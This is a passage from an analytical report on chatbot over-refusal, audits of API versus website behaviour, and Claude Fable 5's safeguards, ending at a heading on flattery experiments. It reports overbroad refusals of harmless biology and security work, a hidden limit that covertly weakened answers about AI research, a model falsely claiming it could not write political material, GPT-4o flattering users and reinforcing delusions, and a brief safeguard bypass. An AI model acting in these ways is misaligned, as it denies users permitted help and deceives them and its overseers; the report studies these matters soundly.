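Kireyev calculated how strong a hidden difference of this kind would have to be to overturn the results from matched pairs. In four of the seven pools with a clear loss, including the two earlier GPT-4 versions, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. A weaker difference could overturn the results for the other three.

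Repeated attempts are another problem. In the three largest WildChat pools, between 77% and 84% of the matched pairs came from a single IP address, so a typical pair is probably one person who sent the same prompt twice. If someone gets a refusal, pastes the prompt into a new chat and continues after getting an answer, they count as one user lost and one retained, although they never left. Comparing only different addresses raised the loss for GPT-4 Turbo from 11.9 to 27.6 points, but the refused users in those pairs may also have retried in a new chat, so the larger figure may still count people who stayed as lost.

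The labels are less of a concern for the largest effects, which persisted when a second judge, WildGuard, relabelled the replies. The three GPT-4 versions then showed losses of 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points. Smaller effects were less stable. Vicuna-13B's loss was no longer significant, while the base Llama model, which had not been trained to refuse, now showed a small loss of 2.4 points. Kireyev had suggested that the loss from refusals arises with safety training, partly because the base Llama model showed no loss under the original labels.

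None of the models is recent, and Kireyev warns against applying figures from these two sites to consumer products. The outcome is also only whether a user sends one more message, which is weak evidence of whether they will return the next month.

### Why companies rarely randomise refusals

A randomised (A/B) test would avoid most of these problems. Kireyev gives several reasons such tests of refusal policy are rare. To measure the losses from refusals, a company would have to deliberately answer some risky requests that it would refuse under its policy. A business that rents a model through a programming interface can't adjust how readily the model refuses, and if it switches to another provider, the quality, style, speed and price change at the same time. No one can run a new experiment on a model that is no longer in service.

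The ethical objection to randomising refusals is strong for dangerous requests but much weaker for harmless ones. A company could randomly apply a stricter or looser classifier to requests that its reviewers consider harmless. It could also randomise the wording of refusals, which needn't involve answering anything risky.

Companies already randomise other changes to their chatbots, as OpenAI did with versions of GPT-4o. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an eight-day test in which customers of a support service got either the existing bot or a new AI agent, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The new agent handled 80.8% of conversations automatically, compared with 63.3% for the existing bot, and 39.8% of its customers got in touch again within five days, compared with 42.7%. In customer support, a returning customer often has an unsolved problem,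 so the company wants fewer customers to return. A company that tested refusals would also have to decide whether a returning user is a good or bad sign for its product before it could interpret the result.

### Figures on longer-term retention

No company seems to have published a figure from 2025 or 2026 for how many customers it lost because of refusals. Kireyev cites research by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues (2020) on a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failure to make progress. Those failures weren't safety refusals, and some of the customers might have left anyway.

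Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, has come closest to reporting a loss of users from refusals. Its chief executive said that filtered characters, limits on romantic conversations and other protections for teenagers had lost the company much of its under-18 user base, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, but he gave no number. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* puts under-18s at around 10% of roughly 20 million monthly users, a share that had been declining. The protections also included notifications about time spent and a tool for parents, either of which could have driven teenagers away without any refusal.

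In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told OpenAI's staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its strongest competitive pressure ever, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Gizmodo reports that at about the same time, OpenAI announced it would relax some restrictions and give the chatbot more "personality". The safeguards, the chatbot's personality and the competition all changed within months, so even exact user numbers wouldn't show how many people left because of a refusal.

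## Audits of chatbots as the public meets them

Safety evaluators usually test a model through its API, the interface that other software uses to send it requests. Most people instead use a website or an app, where the company has added a hidden system prompt, filters, and rules that can differ by account and country. Any of these can make the chatbot refuse a request that the model would answer through the API.

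Outside researchers audit these products by sending their own prompts and recording the replies. Even auditors mostly use the API, because it is faster and cheaper. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) accepts testing a copy of a chatbot when auditors can't afford to query the real one, but advises them to check whether the real one relies on extra guardrails.

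Testing a model through its API rather than its website affects results even on ordinary questions. Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Changing the API's settings, or adding system prompts that had circulated publicly, didn't reliably close it. The companies don't reveal exactly which model answers on the website, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models. None of the nine benchmarks tested harmful requests or over-refusal.

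A chatbot can behave more or less harmfully through the API than on its website. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 56 long conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half on the ChatGPT website. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o flattered the user, escalated and reinforced delusions nearly twice as much through the API as on the website. It also suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 was somewhat worse on the website. OpenAI offers these API versions specifically for studying how the chatbot behaves, but an evaluation that used them would have made GPT-4o look more dangerous than the product and GPT-5 a little safer.

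### The same statements through both routes

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared how cautiously models respond to sensitive statements through the API and on chatbot websites. During one week in October 2025, they sent 100 statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through the API, and typed the same statements into the websites by hand. The statements covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other offensive topics, and ranged from "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" to a request for help killing the leader of the user's country.

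Judges then looked at each pair of replies and decided which was more moderated, meaning that it refused, changed the subject, left out details or added warnings. Two of the researchers judged together, and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged alone. These are the numbers of statements, out of 100, on which they found one route stricter:

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
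|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Every judge found the website stricter more often than it found the API stricter, but the judges differed widely on how often. The researchers saw a difference in only 14 of 200 pairs. They found the website stricter in nine and the API stricter in five, a split that could easily be due to chance, as could GPT-4o's split for either product. Only Claude's verdicts show a clear gap, and on ChatGPT they matched the researchers' verdicts for 14% of the statements.

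GPT-4o's 18% is the share of statements for which the website's reply was more cautious than the API's. It isn't a refusal rate, since the difference might be one extra warning. A separate classifier, which labelled each reply on its own, flagged 86% of ChatGPT's website replies as moderated and 26% of its API replies. For Gemini, it flagged fewer replies on the website (78%) than through the API (89%).

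ChatGPT's website replies were also about twice as long as its API replies, so many of the replies that Claude considered more restricted were probably the longer ones. The extra text could be warnings or help. Lipphardt and colleagues collected only one reply per statement from each route, so it's hard to separate the effect of the route from random variation. They also didn't include a set of harmless statements, so the study can't give an over-refusal rate. The study suggests that the websites, especially ChatGPT's, are more cautious, but it doesn't show by how much. Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1, which refused harmless requests slightly more often on claude.ai than through the API, are a clearer example of the same pattern.

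Either the chat website or the API can be the stricter way to reach a model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a model that was asked to score the reliability of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics. It refused all 15 times on its chat interface, but through the API the same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time. In a second model family, the refusals came through the API.

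### Countries and languages

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a larger study by the same team (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues), appeared at a security conference in February 2026. It covers more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive statements in 13 languages. The researchers ran some of the models on their own servers and reached the others through APIs, using connections in up to 12 countries. They counted outright refusals and "soft" moderation, such as evasive answers, long disclaimers, missing details and falsehoods.

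Models moderated 33.8% of replies to statements in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. German statements drew the most outright refusals, while Zulu statements drew the most soft moderation. The researchers suspect that models respond more cautiously to Zulu because their training data contains little of it, but they didn't test this.

Moderation also varied with the user's location. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than half of its replies about German politics when the connection came from India, about 35% when it came from Germany and about 29% when it came from Brazil. Russia had the highest average of any country, at 33.0%, but this may partly reflect which models Russians could use. OpenAI's and Google's models weren't available there, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated more than any other model overall, was available.

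Moderation often varied more between models than between places. On statements about sexuality chosen for Germany, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4% of its replies and GPT-4.1 moderated 6.9%. On religion in China, DeepSeek's online service moderated 41.4%, the same DeepSeek model on the researchers' own servers about 24%, and GPT-4o mini 1.7%. DeepSeek's service therefore seems to add its own restrictions. Across all topics, DeepSeek's soft moderation rate was 26.8% online and 23.2% on the researchers' servers, although the study's abstract reports the online rate as the lower of the two.

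Moderated replies had a median length of 398 characters, compared with 906 for the others. This difference is a poor measure of what users lose, because the two groups of replies mostly respond to different statements. The definition of soft moderation is also very broad. When a user called gay people a burden on society and the model said that it strongly disagreed, the reply counted as moderated, although a short rebuttal like that withholds no information. But when someone asked Qwen 3 about the persecution of the Uyghurs, it repeated the Chinese government's denials. That is worse for the user than a refusal, and a test that counts only refusals would miss it.

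### Requests for political criticism

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram, tested ten models with requests that are lawful in most democracies. The requests were for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising those in power, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent every request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address.

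On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
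| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, must have averaged roughly 45% and 66% to produce the overall figures.

Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick would score as far more helpful than GPT-5.2 on an over-refusal test limited to the permissive places. But GPT-5.2 refused the least of the three when the request was about the restrictive places. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast show that a company can avoid these refusals altogether, though both models also justified or depicted violence against leaders more readily than the rest.

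Taiwan was an exception among the permissive places, with the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Taiwan's president and all five against the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Some of its refusals included the false claim that it couldn't write such material about any political figure, which could mislead people about what the product can do.

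A model can't verify that the user is in Australia, and someone who hands out such a flyer in Bangkok could go to prison. That is a good reason to include a warning but a weaker reason to refuse, since a refusal also denies help to exiles, students and anyone else who can protest legally.

The Board accessed the models through cloud companies' APIs with the optional filters switched off. Its figures therefore describe the models themselves, not the public apps, which could be stricter or more permissive.

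### Refusals that change without notice

Most audits happen once, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. The system asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. In 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of these requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. These figures may overstate the improvement, because they exclude replies that cut or altered the text without notice, which were more common from newer models such as GPT-5.

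In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% within two weeks, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. OpenAI had announced no change. Texas was passing a law against abortion medication at the time, but the researchers can only speculate about a connection.

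Such jumps involve only a few pages and could be random. GPT-4.1 refused 173 of the pages in some rounds and repeated them in others, so the researchers ran several requests 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused before, 75 times. If a refusal had been that likely in earlier rounds, the chance of getting through even two of them without one would have been only 1 in 16. The change on abortion was therefore probably real, but the evidence for a change on Israel is weaker.

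New releases can also make a model refuse more or less. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 of the 141 biology prompts in Weidener and colleagues' test that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of the 23 were benign. It answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. Both of the refusals in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* weakened in the next release. Behaviour can change even when the version name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API version twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

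A safety pass or an over-refusal rate therefore applies only to the configuration tested and the date of the test. The result can change with the model version, access route, system prompt, filters and their updates, language and user's country. A buyer relying on a figure from the launch should at least rerun a small sample of the test on the product they will use, repeating each prompt several times and including some harmless prompts as controls.

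### Invented prompts and absent users

These audits use prompts that researchers wrote or selected. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to repeat a Wikipedia page, and nobody outside the companies knows how many people ask for protest flyers. Neither the Oversight Board's 34% nor a score on a benchmark of borderline prompts can therefore be converted into a rate of refusals per thousand conversations.

The audits also don't observe real users. In Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, a language model played the person with delusions. An audit records that a chatbot refused a flyer request, but not whether a real person would then reword it, open a competing chatbot or write the flyer themselves.

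Users' own complaints can be quite different from what auditors test. In July 2026, the head of Google's Gemini app asked on X what the app still did badly and got more than 1,700 replies. According to Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026), the top complaint was unreliable connections to Google's other products, such as Gmail and Docs. Two of the ten main requests concerned restrictions, one on images of celebrities and one on watermarks. Most of the others concerned features that were missing or worked badly. People who reply to an executive on X are not a representative sample of users, and those who stopped using Gemini over a refusal may not have replied.

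## Claude Fable 5: one model under two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards removed, was for a small group of organisations that defend important software. Both use the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so if Mythos does better at a task, the safeguards are the likely reason. Outsiders can rarely see so clearly how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness.

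### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

Fable 5's safety classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. For cybersecurity, a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them.

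Anthropic explains in the system card that after a block on the website or in the apps, the next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the API get only a refusal with a reason, unless they have switched fallback on.

In the formula for value, a wrong refusal leaves the user worse off by b + c, where b is the benefit of an answer and c is the annoyance. A wrong fallback leaves the user worse off by b − b′ + c, where b′ is the benefit of the weaker model's answer. If Opus 4.8 can answer the question just as well, the user suffers only the annoyance. If only the newer model can do the task, b′ is close to zero and the fallback is hardly better than a refusal.

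### Strong test results and blocked biology questions

Fable 5 did very well in safety tests. In a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour). The UK's AI Security Institute did make some progress towards one. The model complied with none of another outside tester's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even those that used publicly known jailbreaks.

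The over-refusal results looked just as good, but these tests also left out the classifiers, as with Fable 5.1. In its September system card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive topics through the API and 0.59% on claude.ai. A reader who saw only these two sets of results would have expected a product that was hard to misuse and almost never refused harmless requests.

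Within a day, however, customers were getting refusals to harmless questions, as Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Rob T. Lee, a research chief at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that the system had rerouted his routine work on incident response and forensics.

An informal test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam benchmark to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of them:

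| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose, and the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. The test also covers only one product at one point in time, but the result of 15 out of 15 is hard to explain by these limitations.

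Anthropic later confirmed that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The classifier was therefore working as intended when it blocked questions about giraffes as well as pathogens.

### What an average of under 5% conceals

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average doesn't show how the interruptions were distributed among users. A 5% rate could mean that every user had one session in 20 interrupted, a small loss for each, or that one user in 20 had every session interrupted and so had little reason to use the model.

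*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from independent evaluators. Artificial Analysis ran ten tests of economically useful tasks, Vals AI ran a mixture of public and private benchmarks, and the team behind Agents' Last Exam gave models long tasks to complete with software tools. The share of work that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 depended heavily on the subject:

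| What people asked Fable 5 to do | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| All sessions, according to Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' tasks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The article also gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. The task is harmless, but it presumably looks like an attacker reverse-engineering software.

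Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure:

| Test | With fallback | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The safeguards moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on the science questions. In the version with fallback, Opus 4.8 must have supplied about two in five of the correct answers. But a buyer who looked only at the overall score would conclude that the safeguards barely reduced its performance.

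Because the website uses fallback, a student there would still have got a correct answer to nearly every science question, but a company that had built a science tutor on the API without switching fallback on would have made its product far worse by upgrading.

Fallback seems to recover less on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. When Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%, close to the 15.8% Opus 4.8 achieved by itself. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what users lost.

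Anthropic published a cleaner comparison in September, when it released the next version of the model, again as a pair. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. The gap is about twice the uncertainty in the difference, so it is probably real. The gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which scored 45% and 42%, could be due to chance.

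Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model that anyone could already use, scored 52.3% on the same benchmark. The new model beat it by 8.6 points under the looser safeguards but by only 3.5 points under the stricter ones, so more than half of the improvement didn't reach the public. Here too, the losses were probably concentrated in a few tasks, since a formal proof shouldn't set off a biology or hacking classifier.

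The safeguards had another drawback that refusal counts don't measure. Anthropic required all customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to expose its private questions on those terms. Businesses with confidential data may have had the same objection. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic introduced an alternative for enterprises in September, with protections that it describes as equivalent to keeping no data.

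### The hidden limit on AI research

At launch, Fable 5 had a further safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. It made Fable 5's answers less useful, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, without giving notice or switching to another model. Anthropic has since rewritten this part of the system card, but *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original.

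The original text estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent as much traffic as the average customer, the limit would affect roughly 30% of their requests. They may well send more than average, which would lower that share, but the 0.03% figure clearly understates what they stood to lose.

This was an extreme form of under-helpfulness, because the answer looked complete and the user had no reason to try a different model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage", and that Behnam Neyshabur, who had worked at Anthropic on automating science, complained that it would also hold back people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

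In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, found the visible filters frustrating but thought Anthropic had every right to use them. He could no longer trust the model in his own field because the hidden safeguard left him unable to tell whether a poor answer was the best the model could do.

Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within 48 hours. It would now visibly send requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8, as it did with those about biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be more robust, because people can probe it until they find a way round it, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. Anthropic had chosen the hidden version to launch quickly.

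Making the safeguards visible therefore meant blocking more users. ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's developer account, warned that false positives would increase while the company improved the classifiers (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). Most of the critics seem to have preferred this to hidden safeguards. In the experiment on refusal styles, people preferred vague answers to open refusals, but the critics' anger suggests that this preference may not last once people learn that the answers hold something back.

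### Three weeks offline and a stricter return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both products. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so for nearly three weeks the public could not use a model with excellent safety results.

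Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. The researchers had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated the flaw. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifier to block help that was already available elsewhere, which it calls a safety margin. The classifier blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier model's. Because Anthropic chose a very low cutoff for blocking and real attacks are so rare, most of the resulting blocks were probably mistakes.

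Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, a bypass that exposed no special danger led to a worse product for ordinary programmers. The company was under pressure to block the technique quickly, and the quickest way to do that is to lower the cutoff at which a classifier flags requests.

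### Fewer blocks from August to November

Over the next few months, Anthropic reported three large reductions:

| Date | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| August | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

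*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the August update. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define dangerous biology, spelled out the harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The 85% is an average across Anthropic's products. After the update, people could get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the blocking had become a running joke by then, and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

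Professional biologists, who had the most to gain from a better model, benefited much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by this time Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The number of fallbacks fell as much as it did because everyday questions are common.

Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a blog post from a company that sells its own controls for AI agents, quotes the September figure from Anthropic's announcement. According to the system card, the new classifiers made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, so the update did more than reverse July's tightening.

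Pogorelec (2026) breaks down the November figure in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. For those to average 55%, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks in the two fields must have been about cybersecurity.

If the successive reductions can be multiplied, biology fallbacks had fallen to about 9% of their original level by November (0.15 × 0.60), and cybersecurity interventions to about 16% of their level before the September update (0.40 × 0.40). These estimates are rough, because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and at different times. Some of the decline could also come from users, such as biologists, who learned that Fable blocks their questions and took them elsewhere.

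All three figures come from the company, and they count interruptions. They don't show whether users became more satisfied or got more work done. A blocked question about giraffes also counts the same as a block that ruins a day's analysis.

### Is the trade-off fixed?

Anthropic reports that blocking fewer requests didn't weaken protection, as it would have if the company had only raised the cutoff. An automated attacker had about as much success against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and the company says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If that is right, the classifiers got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and much of the over-blocking in June happened because the classifier was unfinished rather than because safety required it.

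Part of the September improvement, however, came from a change in which requests were forbidden. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. Anthropic continued to block searches of compiled programs, because defenders usually have their software's source code, while attackers more often have only the compiled program. The distinction is sensible, but allowing source code searches would have reduced blocks even if the classifier had been no more accurate.

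The evidence that protection is equal is weaker for biology. Anthropic says it verified that the August classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say what share of such requests gets through. A small loss of protection could easily go unnoticed, and in biology even a small loss might matter a lot.

Better classifiers can ease the trade-off, but each stronger model gives the company a reason to be more cautious again. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor, and its classifiers still blocked more defensive coding work than those of Opus 5. Other developers face the same pressure. Kelly quotes a warning from OpenAI that week that the safeguards on its new model Astra would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend".

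### Access for verified professionals

Trusted-access programmes can distinguish a network defender from an attacker who sends the same request by considering who is asking. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing, its scheme for securing important software. It later opened a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists and extended its Cyber Verification Program, which vets security professionals, to include Mythos. In theory, trusted access is better than moving the cutoff for everyone, because it can reduce wrongful blocks without helping anonymous attackers.

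The benefits reach people unevenly. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Large customers could also use Mythos indirectly, since any Claude Enterprise subscriber could scan their code with a security product that runs on it. A freelance security researcher in Nairobi or a biologist at a small university would have found it much harder to get access.

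Verification takes effort even for those who qualify. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), an Estonian developer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he was responsible for. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. To get an exemption from the safeguards, he would have had to submit an identity document, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several working days, with no guarantee of approval. He used an open-weight model instead, and it confirmed the problem and helped him fix it.

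This is one angry blog post, with no mention of which Claude model was involved. But it's easy to believe that a bank can spare an employee to fill in the forms, while someone with a one-line fix would spend longer applying than making the fix.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main argument is that building a more precise biology classifier first would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing it with a broad classifier meant that programmers and lawyers could use the new model immediately, while biologists kept roughly what they already had.

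The company's biology tests also suggested that the model could give a malicious user serious help that wasn't available anywhere else. The company concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In one crop-protection exercise, teams of biologists used the model to work on a plant disease problem. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than all three teams with one. If a model can make up for missing expertise in useful research, it might do the same for someone who wants to cause harm.

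The case for the broad safeguards is strong if the alternative was to delay the launch. When the website sent a biologist's question to Opus 4.8, she was about as well off as before the launch, apart from the interruption.

The critics' alternative is the same launch with narrower filters. The Estonian developer points out that criminals don't apply for permission but use open models without safeguards, so the burden falls on honest people. He is largely right about requests inside the safety margin, since even Haiku 4.5 could do what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5. Anthropic answers that the margin exists to prevent access to the more dangerous abilities beyond it, which open models don't yet have. That is a good reason for some margin, but it doesn't show that the margin had to include high-school biology.

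A better classifier wouldn't resolve the objection to the limits on AI research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while stopping others from doing so. Anthropic says it fears speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also told Fortune (2026) that it didn't want foreign adversaries to improve their AI at America's expense. These reasons may be sincere, but the restriction also protects the company from competitors, and its terms of service already forbid them to use Claude to build rival models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive contributed.

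In response to the August update, critics can say that questions about lab results were just as harmless in June. Anthropic can reply that allowing them is easy, and that the hard part is doing so without also allowing weapons requests disguised as medical questions. Who is right depends on how much harm the broad filter prevented in its first two months. In its announcements, Anthropic says how many fallbacks it later removed but doesn't estimate how many dangerous requests the original filter stopped that a narrower one would have missed.

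## When users approve of worse behaviour

People can approve of answers that serve them badly, as they did when they rated false answers above refusals. User ratings can therefore mislead a developer who relies on them instead of safety tests to judge what users gain. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had liked in testing, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have.

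### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April 2025, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from 2 May 2025, explains the training. In the last stage, several reward signals score the model's replies, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

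The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before anyone uses it, generally looked good. OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Their thumbs ratings, choices between paired replies and usage suggested that they liked it.

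The A/B test was a weak check on this fault, because both the training and the test used thumbs ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them whether or not its answers improve.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on its good metrics over these vague concerns and released the model. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company saw that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

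Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to sometimes run a trial with volunteers before launch.

User feedback is still worth heeding after this episode, since it helped expose the problem in the first two days. Averaged ratings from a small test had hidden it, but it soon became obvious from the reactions of a much larger public.

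### Experiments on flattery

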